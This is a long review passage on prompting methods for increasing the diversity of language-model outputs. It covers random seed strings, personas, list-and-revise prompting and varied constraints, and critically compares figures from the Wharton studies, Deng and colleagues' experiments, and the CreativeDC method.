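The most useful comparison is with the first row. Both prompts asked for a unique answer, but only one gave the model a way to make separate calls differ, and that prompt produced about one and a half more distinct answers. On a larger set of real user requests, the number rose from 3.39 to 5.25. The benefit over a higher temperature is less clear, since a temperature of 1.0 gave fewer distinct answers but slightly higher utility. Sakana AI, the company behind the method, claims in its summary *String Seed of Thought* that the method beat other approaches in all six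 categories of the benchmark. In the paper's results, however, it tied with a higher temperature on naming. On product recommendations, it tied with paraphrasing and did worse than strings supplied by software.

A later test on newer models was less encouraging. *Gacha Decoding* supplied a random string with each request and collected 256 answers. On open-ended chat, the Vendi score for usable answers rose from 1.84 to 2.89 with Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 1.94 to 2.05 with GPT-5.5. On stories, the score rose from 5.5 to 6.1 with Claude and fell slightly with GPT-5.5. Plain lists scored above 7 on chat with both models.

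The software, not the model, supplied these strings, but that probably explains little of the weaker result, since supplied strings did almost as well as the model's own on DeepSeek-R1. The two tests also used different measures, and a count of distinct answers among eight can rise a lot while an embedding score for 256 answers barely moves. The random strings did have one advantage over lists, keeping most of their variety under greedy decoding on three open models while plain lists lost much more.

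Random text seems to help more when the answer depends on it more closely. A model can easily ignore a random word placed before the question, and it still has to interpret a random string. Recoding-Decoding, which forces each sentence to begin with random letters, produced much larger changes in Luo and colleagues' tests, but those tests used different tasks.

### Which prompts help, and on which measure

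| Prompt | Each answer more unusual? | Set more varied? |
|---|---|---|
| One example, or step-by-step prompting | No | No gain reported |
| Ban on titles and colons | No | Less varied, at least in wording |
| Creative persona, or "be weird" | Yes, on most models | No gain reported |
| "Think outside the box" | Yes | Slightly, within a list |
| Surprising adjective in the task | Yes | Less varied within a list |
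| "Stand out from other responses" | Yes, by automatic scores | Slightly, across separate calls |
| Random word before the question | Not measured | Slightly on most models, across separate calls |
| Random string that determines the choice | Not measured | Yes on DeepSeek-R1, across separate calls; weaker on newer models |

Someone who wants a single unusual idea can therefore benefit from simply asking for one. A teacher or company that sends the same request a thousand times needs to put something different in each call, such as a random string, an assigned direction or a persona. Even then, the model has to come up with enough good options to choose from.

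## Listing, revising and expanding product ideas

A company that brainstorms new products will build only a few of them, so coming up with near-duplicates is partly wasted effort. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have studied this by asking for ideas for a physical product for American college students that could sell for less than about $50. MBA students did the same task before language models were widely used, so the researchers have human ideas for comparison.

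### Thirty-five prompts compared

In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) tested 35 prompts, mostly on the original GPT-4. They ran nearly every prompt in ten sessions of 100 ideas each. A prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between ideas from the same session. The table shows a selection of prompts, with those that produced the most varied ideas at the top.

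| Source of the ideas | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.243 |
| List-and-revise prompt | 0.255 |
| "Extremely creative entrepreneur" persona | 0.348 |
| Steve Jobs persona | 0.368 |
| Offer of a $200 tip | 0.374 |
| Plain request | 0.377 |
| Brainstorming advice from *Harvard Business Review* | 0.387 |
| Five good earlier ideas as examples | 0.403 |
| The same examples with a table of their similarities | 0.432 |

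Only the list-and-revise prompt produced ideas nearly as varied as the students'. The students' score is hard to match because it pools ideas from many people who worked alone, while each model session had to produce 100 ideas by itself. The magazine advice and the examples lengthened the prompt but made the ideas more alike, so Meincke and colleagues' conclusion that longer and more elaborate prompts work well doesn't hold as a general rule in their table.

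The successful prompt starts with the whole brief, including the price limit, and then sets out three steps:

1. List 100 ideas as short titles only.
2. Go through the list, check whether the ideas are bold and different, and change them where necessary to make them more so. No two may be the same.
3. Give each idea a name and expand it into a description of 40 to 80 words.

With the plain request, the model writes a full paragraph about each idea before starting the next. Listing short titles first leaves less text to influence later ideas, which is part of why Deng and colleagues expect the method to reduce fixation. The prompt separates listing the titles from expanding them, but it includes all the requirements from the start and has no instruction to set them aside while generating ideas.

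In about 15% of runs, the model judged its ideas already bold enough and revised none of them. Meincke and colleagues dropped those runs, so the score of 0.255 covers only runs in which the model followed the instructions.

A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the list-and-revise prompt ran on a newer model, a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, because the original GPT-4 could not handle a list-and-revise session of 100 ideas. The study also tested a very similar revision step on the original model, giving it ideas from four separate sessions and telling it to pick the bold and different ones and make them bolder and more different. That prompt scored 0.393, slightly worse than the plain request, though this came from a single pool of 100 ideas. Some of the apparent success of list-and-revise prompting could therefore be due to the newer model.

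### Estimating the supply of ideas

A second experiment avoided this flaw by running both the plain and the list-and-revise prompts on the newer model. Each session produced about 1,200 ideas, and all earlier ideas stayed in the conversation. List-and-revise prompting produced more varied ideas at first, especially between the 100th and the 500th, but the advantage had disappeared by about the 750th.

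Meincke and colleagues then estimated how many different ideas each prompt could ever produce, using a method that ecologists apply to animal populations. If someone keeps catching fish and throwing them back, the share of repeat catches indicates how many fish the pond holds. For N ideas drawn from a supply of T equally likely ones, the expected number of distinct ideas is

u = T × (1 − e^(−N/T)).

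With N = 1,200 and T = 4,700, u is about 1,060, so roughly 12% of the ideas are repeats. The list-and-revise prompt had 11.7% repeats, which gave an estimated supply of about 4,700 ideas. The plain prompt had 13.8% repeats, which gave an estimate of about 3,700.

A difference of about 25 repeats in 1,200 ideas thus becomes a difference of 1,000 in the estimate. The count of repeats also depends on a cut-off, because two ideas counted as the same only if their similarity was at least 0.8. A gel seat cushion and a memory foam seat cushion scored 0.74, so they counted as different, although the paper describes them as "almost identical". The formula also assumes that each idea is drawn independently and that all ideas are equally likely. But the model generated ideas with its earlier output in context, and some products came up far more often than others. In a separate check of about 1,200 ideas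 from all the prompts, 30 were collapsible laundry hampers. The estimates are better evidence of which prompts produce fewer repeats than of how many ideas exist.

### Two prompts called chain-of-thought

The Wharton researchers call their three-step prompt chain-of-thought prompting, and Deng and colleagues use the same name. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), Wei and colleagues had earlier introduced the term for handwritten prompts that lead the model through intermediate reasoning steps. Kojima and colleagues then found that just adding "Let's think step by step" also improved performance. That instruction doesn't tell a model to list several ideas, compare them or change the ones that are too alike.

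Different kinds of prompt are called "chain-of-thought", which makes compatible results look contradictory. Wharton's prompt came first among the 35. The one that Haase and colleagues tested on uses for a plastic bottle left originality almost unchanged, and Nguyen and colleagues found that a similar prompt produced no more distinct programming exercises than direct prompting. Unlike Wharton's, both of these were step-by-step prompts. Readers could miss the difference because Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* describes the school's method as breaking the task into "smaller, structured steps", which could fit either kind.

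### Newer models, temperature and pooling

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) returned to the task with a larger set of studies in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. They first compared 200 student ideas from 2021 with 200 from the original GPT-4. Potential customers were more willing to buy GPT-4's products, and 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas were GPT-4's. GPT-4's ideas were also much more similar to each other than the students' ideas were. Because wording can distort similarity scores based on embeddings, the researchers had another model rewrite all 400 ideas in one neutral style. Between 80% and 90% of the gap in similarity remained, so most of it came from the products themselves.

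The researchers then gave other models the same task. The diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity, so a higher score means more varied ideas. Each score comes from 100 ideas, which the researchers drew at random from 2,000 for every model except GPT-4.

| Source of the ideas | Release | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Students | | 0.773 |
| Pool of four models | | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
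| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.682 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

Terwiesch and colleagues report that newer models tend to be more varied, but the trend is weak. GPT-4o was less varied than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and o3-mini, one of the newest models, came last because a large share of its ideas were desk organisers. GPT-4's low score is also partly due to its settings, since it ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the others ran at their defaults. The table includes no models released after February 2025, so the trend may not extend to current ones.

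GPT-4 Turbo's diversity score of 0.756, reached with no special prompt, means its ideas had an average similarity of 0.244. That is slightly lower than the 0.255 that list-and-revise prompting achieved in the 2024 study on an earlier version of the same model. The two studies sampled ideas differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they strengthen the suspicion that the newer model accounted for much of the 2024 result.

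Temperature had a moderate effect. GPT-4o scored 0.618 at temperature 0, 0.626 at 0.5 and 0.679 at 1. Above 1, its output often stopped making sense.

The pool combined 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The difference between its score and the students' was not statistically significant, but the pool scored only 0.007 above GPT-4 Turbo alone. About three-quarters of the pairs in such a pool contain ideas from two different models. The published scores imply an average distance of about 0.77 for those pairs and about 0.74 for pairs from the same model. Pooling therefore adds a little variety, and it protects a company that doesn't know which model is best for its task. For example, switching from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to the pool would raise the score by 0.081.

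### Seven changes to the process

Terwiesch and colleagues next tried to get more variety from GPT-4o. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between plain GPT-4o and the students each method closed.

| Method | Diversity | Change from plain GPT-4o | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random student persona in each session | 0.757 | +0.078 | 83% |
| New solutions to problems that students had identified | 0.739 | +0.060 | 64% |
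| Random design constraint in each session | 0.735 | +0.056 | 60% |
| List-and-revise prompting | 0.698 | +0.019 | 20% |
| Random Shakespeare sonnet in each session | 0.686 | +0.007 | 7% |
| Each idea made "bolder" twice | 0.575 | −0.104 | none |
| One idea per session | 0.452 | −0.227 | none |

List-and-revise prompting helped much less than the 2024 comparison suggested, but the prompt had changed. GPT-4o was now asked for ten ideas at a time instead of 100, because it did not always follow every step on longer lists. It revised each batch to make those ten ideas differ from one another. It could still see the earlier batches but was not told to compare the new ideas with them. The prompt also no longer limited the first list to short titles.

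The sampling may also have affected the results. In 2024, the list-and-revise prompt and the plain request were scored by comparing ideas from the same session. For the personas, constraints and sonnets in 2026, the researchers ran 20 sessions of 100 ideas and drew 100 from the total, so about 95% of the pairs came from different sessions. A score based on this sampling mostly measures diversity across sessions, which favours methods that start each session differently. Revision makes ideas differ within a session, so the list-and-revise score would miss most of that benefit if the researchers also drew those ideas from many sessions.

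Generating one idea per session produced the least varied ideas, even though the sessions could not influence one another. A model's most obvious ideas tend to come early, as Meincke and colleagues noticed in 2024, so 100 separate sessions produce mostly obvious ideas. A model that generates 100 ideas in one session has to go beyond the obvious ones.

The "bolder" method prompted the model to make each of 100 existing ideas bolder, then repeated the instruction on the results. Many of the ideas ended up with similar additions, particularly scents. In list-and-revise prompting, the model also has to make ideas bolder, but it revises them as a list and has to make them different from one another. The comparison suggests that the variety comes from the instruction to make the ideas different, though no experiment here tested the two instructions separately.

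In the method based on students' problems, GPT-4o read 100 student ideas and proposed ten other solutions to the problem behind each one. The researchers then kept one of the ten at random for each idea. The resulting ideas scored well partly because they started from needs people had already noticed. This shows that a model can preserve variety that people supply, which is useful to a company with a long list of customer complaints.

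The success of random personas may not carry over to other tasks. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study by Boussioux and colleagues, in which GPT-4 proposed business ideas for reusing and recycling materials. Random personas made those ideas more alike in all four comparisons, in one case raising the average similarity from 0.465 to 0.560. However, each set contained only 30 ideas, and the task and model were different.

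Customers rated the original ideas but not those from the seven methods. The table therefore measures only variety, and some of a method's variety could have come from products that no student would buy.

### Fixed and varied constraints

GPT-4o's product ideas became more varied when the ideas in each session had to satisfy a constraint, such as folding flat to fit in an envelope or working without electricity. Several other experiments found that constraints made ideas more alike, as might be expected, since a constraint rules out possible answers. Haase and colleagues got their least varied uses for a bottle when they banned titles and colons, and Yun and colleagues found that putting every request in the same chat template reduced variety.

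The difference is whether the constraint stays the same. Suppose someone gathers ideas under several constraints, with equal numbers from each, and measures their spread as the average squared distance from their mean. Then

total spread = average spread under one constraint + spread of the averages for each constraint.

Suppose unconstrained ideas have a spread of 10 and any single constraint reduces this to 6. If every session has the same constraint, the spread between session averages is zero and the total is 6. If each session has a different constraint, and the averages for those constraints have a spread of 7, the total is 13. Each session is still narrower than an unconstrained one, so someone who runs only one session gets less variety by adding a constraint.

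The broad directions that Ibrahim and colleagues assigned to separate calls increased variety in the same way.

Varying the text helps only if the change affects which ideas the model produces. A different sonnet before each session barely helped, presumably because nothing in a love poem makes one dormitory product more likely than another. Agrawal and Goyal got similarly small gains on most models from unrelated words and sentences. The exception was the small model Gemma 3 4B, for which random letters helped exactly as much as a real word did. That model seems to have responded to almost any added text, whereas larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

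Terwiesch and colleagues also varied how unusual the personas and constraints were. The table shows how far each set fell below the students' diversity score. Plain GPT-4o fell short by 0.094.

| Personas | Shortfall | Constraints | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical business students | 0.088 | Mild, such as coming in more than one colour | 0.053 |
| Wealthy professionals | 0.048 | Practical, such as being stackable | 0.082 |
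| Students of many backgrounds | 0.029 | Demanding, such as being edible or food-safe | 0.044 |
| Unusual people, such as a falconer | 0.037 | Extreme, such as fitting inside a walnut shell | 0.018 |
| Outlandish characters, such as a sentient cloud | 0.055 | Impossible, such as running on happiness | 0.040 |

Nearly identical personas gave almost no improvement, as the formula predicts, because they all pushed the ideas in much the same direction. More outlandish personas did not help further. Their ideas differed more from the students' but still formed clusters, in areas few students had explored.

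The results for constraints are harder to explain, because mild constraints did better than practical ones even though they exclude very little. Each score is based on 100 ideas, and the sets of constraints were small (20 in the demanding set), so a few odd constraints could have had a large effect. The extreme set came closest to the students, but without customer ratings it is unclear whether anyone would want the resulting products.

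### From 100 ideas to 1,000

Because a model's ideas cost almost nothing, a company can also ask for far more of them. Terwiesch and colleagues tested how a larger pool affects coverage, which is how close the model's ideas come to people's ideas. For each of the 200 student ideas, they found the nearest idea in a pool from GPT-4o and recorded the cosine distance between the two. As the pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. With 1,000 ideas, the largest distance for any student idea was still 0.711, down from 0.762 with 100.

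Some decline was certain, because adding ideas to a pool can never move the nearest one further away, so the size of the remaining gap is more informative. Another of the paper's measures connects the student ideas by the shortest possible network, in which the average link is 0.481 long. On average, an idea's nearest neighbour is no further away than that. A student idea was therefore about as far from the nearest of GPT-4o's 1,000 ideas as from the nearest of the other 199 student ideas, or somewhat further. By this rough comparison, GPT-4o needed at least five times as many ideas as the students to cover the same range of ideas.

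The ideas a model misses may be less valuable on average. In the earlier comparison with the original GPT-4, customers' purchase intent for student ideas was about three percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 of distance from anything the model had suggested.

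## Personas and revision tested on people and models

A diversity score for a pool of ideas mixes the variety within sessions with the variety across them, so the Wharton results don't show which of the two a prompt improved. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas*, measured them separately. They also gave the list-and-revise procedure to people. (This is an earlier version of their *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, which adds tests on newer models.)

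### Two ways to lose variety

The first is fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones. People who have just named several US states find it harder to recall the others. When people invent nonsense words after seeing examples, they copy features such as the number of syllables, even when told not to. Earlier ideas in a conversation could have a similar effect on a language model.

Each person knows a small and particular part of what humanity knows, which Deng and colleagues call knowledge partitioning. Asked to name an animal, a vet might say a dog, while an artist might say a peacock. A language model instead starts every session from the same pooled knowledge.

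Pooling knowledge can't by itself make first ideas alike, though. Suppose a model learned the pooled distribution exactly:

P(idea) = Σ w_k × P_k(idea),

where P_k is the distribution of person k's first ideas and w_k is that person's share of the text. Drawing an idea from this is the same as picking a person at random and asking for their first idea. If a hundred people each had a different favourite product and equal shares, ten draws would give between nine and ten different products on average. For ten sessions to start with nearly the same product, something must also have concentrated the probability on a few answers, and the experiments on training stages suggest that instruction tuning and preference training do this. Pooling does remove continuity. A vet remains a vet for all ten ideas, while a model has no such identity unless the prompt supplies one.

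### Ten fitness products each

Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They kept the 99 who had spent little time on other screens, since the rest might have been using a chatbot. Each person proposed ten fitness products, one at a time. GPT-4o did the same in 99 simulated sessions, with its earlier ideas visible each time.

Two further sets of 99 sessions gave the model personas. The ordinary personas were a random sample from a public collection of synthetic characters, including an ink chemist, a hospice nurse supervisor and a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The creative personas were entrepreneurs and investors connected with fitness, such as the founders of Peloton and Lululemon.

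The researchers compared categories instead of embeddings, because embeddings had made a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope look too similar. GPT-4o gave every idea three labels: one of nine health contexts, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms, for 810 possible combinations. For example, it labelled a portable dumbbell set for holidays as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The distance between two ideas is the number of labels on which they differ, from 0 to 3.

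This coding ignores wording, but it is coarse. A resistance band for travellers would probably get the same three labels as the dumbbells. GPT-4o also labelled its own ideas, and its categories may suit some kinds of product better than others.

The table shows total variety, variety within sessions and variety across sessions. The within-session figure is the slope of a line fitted to the number of different labels used so far in a session, so a higher figure means that new labels keep appearing. The across-session figure is the number of different labels covered by the first ideas of ten participants.

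| Source of the ideas | Combinations in 990 ideas | New labels per idea | Labels in ten first ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 206 | 1.04 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 88 | 1.01 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 164 | 0.99 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 210 | 0.88 | 14.4 |

The answers from one GPT-4o session were about as varied as those from one person. But combined answers from many sessions were less varied than combined answers from many people, because the sessions resembled one another far more than the people did.

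People's ideas had an average distance of 2.10 within a person and 2.41 over all pairs. In a group of ten participants with ten ideas each, 450 pairs come from the same participant and 4,500 from different ones, which implies an average of about 2.44 between people. For GPT-4o, the averages were 2.11 within a session and 2.04 over all pairs, which implies about 2.03 between sessions. On average, two GPT-4o ideas from the same session were therefore slightly more different than two from separate sessions.

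### Is it really fixation?

Deng and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4o are about equally fixated, because both are far below the maximum of three new labels per idea. That maximum is too strict a benchmark, because ten ideas with labels drawn evenly at random would cover only about 19 of the 28 labels, even though no idea influenced any other. People covered 12.7 labels and GPT-4o covered 12.5.

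A fairer test compares ten ideas from one session with ten produced independently. Ten people's first ideas covered 14.5 labels, about two more than ten ideas from one person working alone. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 8.4 labels from ten separate first ideas and 12.5 from one session. The comparison is imperfect because first ideas tend to be the most obvious, but it agrees with the Wharton result that one-idea sessions gave the least varied products. Seeing its earlier ideas seems to help the model avoid repeating itself.

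Another of Deng and colleagues' experiments counts against strong fixation. They gave each GPT-4o session a different person's first idea and asked for nine more. If first ideas strongly constrained later ones, the later ideas should have varied more across sessions. But they covered 38.2 combinations per group of ten sessions, the same as without the human ideas. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that a new starting point can't give a model a person's distinctive way of moving from one idea to the next. That seems right, but the result also means the first idea had little effect on the categories of the other nine. It may still have affected details that the labels miss, such as sensors and tracking.

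The low variety within a session may therefore come mostly from the model's narrow range of likely answers. Carichon and colleagues use "fixation" more broadly, to mean models' tendency to return to familiar solutions.

### Chemists and company founders

With ordinary personas, the model matched people on total combinations. The personas increased the number of labels covered by first ideas by 71% and reduced the rate of new labels within a session by 14%. Both changes make sense if a persona acts as a fixed set of interests. The persona of a college student who enjoys Zumba leads to different first ideas than that of a hospice nurse, but the ideas that follow stay close to dance and group exercise.

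Creative personas increased the variety of first ideas by 51% but had no clear effect on variety within sessions. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model associates famous entrepreneurs closely with one another because the same articles mention them. All 99 entrepreneurs also had a connection to fitness or health technology, whereas few of the ordinary personas did. The comparison therefore tests the effect of similarity among the personas as well as the effect of their creativity.

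Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, tested that similarity by designing personas as a set. One of their methods searches a pool for the group whose two closest members are as far apart as possible. Another has a model repeatedly rewrite isolated personas, which produces characters unlike any in the pool. With Gemma 4, an open model, suggestions for unusual uses of objects were 78.8% more varied with the rewritten personas than with the task alone, and 98.5% of the answers were valid. On the Infinity-Chat queries, the rewritten personas separated the answers almost twice as much as random personas did. Sets of personas that were further apart generally produced answers that were further apart, which supports choosing personas for their differences rather than their creativity.

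### Revision by people and by GPT-4o

The second main experiment added list-and-revise prompting to GPT-4o with no persona and with ordinary personas, again with 99 simulated participants in each condition. Another 83 people, screened the same way, followed a similar procedure. They typed ten short summaries on one page, then revised them on the next page to be more distinct. The combinations in the table use 83 participants from each condition.

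| Source of the ideas | Combinations in 830 ideas, without revision | With revision | New labels per idea, without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 197 | 193 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 83 | 152 | 1.01 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 193 | 248 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

For GPT-4o without a persona, list-and-revise prompting increased the rate of new labels within a session by 35%, but the number of labels covered by first ideas rose by only 10%, from 8.4 to 9.2. Deng and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of each session's ten ideas and measured the distance between sessions. The distance was 0.24 by default, 0.32 with list-and-revise prompting and 0.64 with ordinary personas. Combining the two methods worked best because revision mainly increased variety within sessions, while personas mainly increased it across sessions.

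The staged procedure did not help people. Groups of ten covered 25.4 labels with it and 26.3 without it, while their combinations stayed at about 60. Deng and colleagues suggest that people can't easily abandon a line of thought when told to, whereas models readily follow such instructions. A simpler explanation may be the wording of the instructions. The human version required at least 75 characters per idea and told participants that they could add detail to an idea if it already felt unique, so someone could comply without changing any of the ten ideas. This exercise didn't help paid online participants, but people might still benefit from other forms of revision.

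### Revision without the rest of the prompt

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of revision on the model either. GPT-4o returned all ten ideas in one reply with list-and-revise prompting, but wrote them in ten separate calls without it. Asking for ten ideas at once may be enough to make them more varied, and the experiment had no condition that asked for ten finished ideas in one reply without listing or revision.

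In a partial check reported in the later version of the paper, Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the ideas it had already written one at a time and asked it to make them bolder and more different. The number of combinations rose from 85 to 103 without a persona and from 190 to 203 with ordinary personas. The gains from the full procedure were about four times as large, at 69 and 55, so most of the benefit must come from something this check leaves out, such as starting with short titles or producing the whole set together. Revising finished ideas may also be harder because the model tends to keep their details.

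The prompt makes it doubtful that the stages played a larger role. It tells GPT-4o to list short titles, review them, and then return only the final ten ideas and "no other text". GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning in which to write a draft. If it followed these instructions, it never wrote or revised the titles, and the gain came from reading a description of the procedure. The instruction that no two ideas should be the same could have produced much of the gain by itself.

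The persona version of the prompt also told the model to consider what its persona would value in a fitness product and, later, how that persona would approach each idea. These two extra steps strengthen the persona as well as adding revision, so the rise from 193 to 248 combinations can't all be credited to list-and-revise prompting.

### Models that already reason

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so they could list, compare and revise ideas without a special prompt. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiments on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran at a low reasoning setting. The human figures differ slightly from the earlier ones.

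| Source of the ideas | Combinations in up to 990 ideas | New labels per idea | Labels in ten first ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 1.02 | 14.3 |
| Gemini, no persona | 63 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| Gemini, list-and-revise | 135 | 1.20 | 7.1 |
| Gemini, creative personas | 196 | 0.64 | 14.1 |
| Gemini, ordinary personas | 215 | 0.68 | 14.1 |
| Gemini, ordinary personas and list-and-revise | 274 | 1.00 | 15.0 |
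| GPT-5.6 Sol, no persona | 68 | 0.99 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, list-and-revise | 144 | 1.41 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, creative personas | 172 | 0.82 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary personas | 198 | 0.82 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary personas and list-and-revise | 263 | 1.22 | 15.1 |

On both models, personas increased variety across sessions, list-and-revise prompting increased it within sessions, and using both produced the most combinations. With Gemini, list-and-revise prompting made first ideas more alike but more than doubled the total number of combinations.

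Ordinary personas had a smaller advantage over creative ones than on GPT-4o. Both kinds now made the ideas within each session less varied, and first ideas were about equally varied with either. The average distance between ideas was slightly greater with creative personas. Someone using a current model therefore has less reason to avoid famous names, as long as each session gets a different one.

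With no special prompt, both newer models covered fewer combinations than GPT-4o. Gemini's first ideas were still slightly more varied than GPT-4o's, but GPT-5.6 Sol's were very similar from one session to the next, even with reasoning on at a low setting. Its ten first ideas covered 4.2 labels on average, while ten identical ideas would cover three.

GPT-5.6 Sol still benefited from list-and-revise prompting about as much as GPT-4o did, with a 42% increase in new labels per idea compared with 35%. Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol could have drafted and revised in its hidden reasoning. If carrying out the stages were essential, the two models' gains would probably differ more. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody checked what GPT-5.6 Sol wrote before answering.

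Comparisons that switch reasoning on and off in the same model are more informative. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) tested two models and found that reasoning made both models' research ideas less varied and less like people's. With Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas built on what the study calls a "bridge" opportunity rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. Reasoning seems to have made the model more consistently apply the template it already used most. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) tested four models from 2026 and found that ideas based on the same papers stayed clustered even with reasoning on. Giving a model different papers added variety that repeated attempts with the same papers did not.

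Written reasoning doesn't always reduce variety, however. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* suppressed the reasoning in the Think versions of Olmo 3, and the answers stayed about as varied, apart from a small increase for stories. Since the answers were still alike without the reasoning, the loss seems to come from the training data. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found no systematic link between reasoning models and variety across marketing tasks. Terwiesch and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, gave more varied product ideas than DeepSeek V3, the model it is based on, but another reasoning model, o3-mini, gave the least varied ideas of all the models they compared.

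The content of a model's reasoning probably matters more than whether it reasons at all. *CREATE* (2026), a test of how many distinct associations a model can find, compared several prompts. Asking for creative or original answers had weak and inconsistent effects. Telling the model to diverge from its own earlier answers worked best, and list-and-revise prompting includes a very similar instruction.

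### More varied than people, or almost?

Deng and colleagues report that ordinary personas with list-and-revise prompting produced 26% more combinations than people, 248 against 197. The Wharton group found that the best prompts only came close to people. The two groups' results mostly agree on the methods they both tested. List-and-revise prompting alone fell below people in both, and random personas alone roughly matched them. Only Deng and colleagues combined personas with list-and-revise prompting.

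Both the size and direction of the difference depend on the measure. On the broad labels, people were still slightly ahead, with 28 to the model's 27. Deng and colleagues also applied two embedding measures to the full sets of 990 ideas. The first treats ideas as the same concept if a chain of similarities above 0.8 connects them. By this measure, 100% of the combined method's ideas and 98.8% of people's were distinct, which left almost no room for a difference.

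The second compares each idea with the average of all the others, and here people won. Their score was 11.6, against 10.1 for GPT-4o, 11.3 for Gemini and 10.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, all with the combined method. This measure is closely related to the one the Wharton group used. If every idea is a vector v of length 1 and m is the average of the vectors, then

average of v_i · v_j over all pairs = |m|², and average cosine between v_i and m = |m|.

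The first average includes each idea's similarity to itself, but this makes little difference with 990 ideas. The two measures must therefore rank sets in the same order when they use the same embeddings. A score of 11.6 means an average cosine of 0.884, so people's ideas had a pairwise similarity of about 0.78. The figure for GPT-4o with the combined method is about 0.81. Deng and colleagues' best method therefore also produces ideas almost as varied as people's by the Wharton group's kind of measure.

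People's lead on this measure may partly reflect their more varied wording. Embeddings don't always exaggerate the gap between people and models, though. When the researchers counted distinct concepts and put the scores on a common scale, the gap between people and unaided GPT-4o was slightly smaller with embeddings than with categories. The category labels can understate variety because they don't distinguish between products with the same combination of labels. If people explore each combination more thoroughly, the labels won't show it.

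The tasks also differed. The Wharton group asked for cheap physical products for students, each described in a paragraph. Deng and colleagues accepted any fitness product, including apps and coaching subscriptions, described in one sentence. Their task allowed more kinds of product, and the shorter descriptions left less room for repeated details. Personas may also suit fitness products unusually well, because a person's job and hobbies suggest different ways to exercise. In the Wharton group's reanalysis of recycling ideas, random personas made the ideas more alike. But *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* used ten personas to generate 300 story plots, and its title reports a benefit.

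The human baselines also differed. The comparison by Meincke and colleagues favoured the students because their ideas came from many people. Deng and colleagues matched 99 people with 99 sessions of ten ideas each, which is fairer, though the model was also given 99 different personas. Their participants were online workers with no stated experience of product design.

The very small p-values for the pooled comparisons also overstate the certainty. Deng and colleagues repeatedly drew ten participants from the same people or sessions and tested the difference between a hundred such draws, so more draws would make the p-values smaller without adding any participants. The spread of the draws is more useful. Groups of ten people covered 59.7 combinations on average (standard deviation about 4.7), and the combined method covered 65.4 (about 5.0). If the draws follow a normal distribution, ten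 people would still cover more combinations than ten simulated participants about one time in five.

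## Brainstorming a theme before writing a programming exercise

CreativeDC (short for Creative Divergent-Convergent) is a prompt for writing Python exercises. Unlike list-and-revise prompting, it tells the model to ignore one requirement, the programming concept the exercise has to teach, while brainstorming about a theme such as cooking. It is the most direct test so far of whether producing ideas before applying constraints makes the results more varied.

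Nguyen and Singla (2025) introduced the method in a December preprint, *Divergent-Convergent Thinking in Large Language Models for Creative Problem Generation*. Nguyen and colleagues published a revised study, with human evaluators, at a conference on educational data mining in June 2026.

### From Wallas and Guilford to a prompt

Both papers trace the method to psychology. In *The Art of Thought* (1926), Graham Wallas divided creative work into preparation (studying a problem), incubation (leaving it alone for a while), illumination (having an idea) and verification (checking it). Thirty years later, J. P. Guilford distinguished divergent from convergent thinking.

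Psychologists' tests of creativity mostly measure divergent thinking, for instance by asking for unusual uses of an object. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) points out that such tests miss the selecting and refining that creative work often needs. Selection also matters in a staged prompt, because a model could write a varied list of ideas and still choose the same one every time.

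CreativeDC draws more on Guilford than on Wallas. Its two stages match Guilford's divergent and convergent thinking, but nothing in the prompt corresponds to Wallas's incubation, because a model that writes one continuous response has no time away from the problem. A theory about people is also weak evidence about language models. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, for example, list-and-revise instructions helped GPT-4o but not people.

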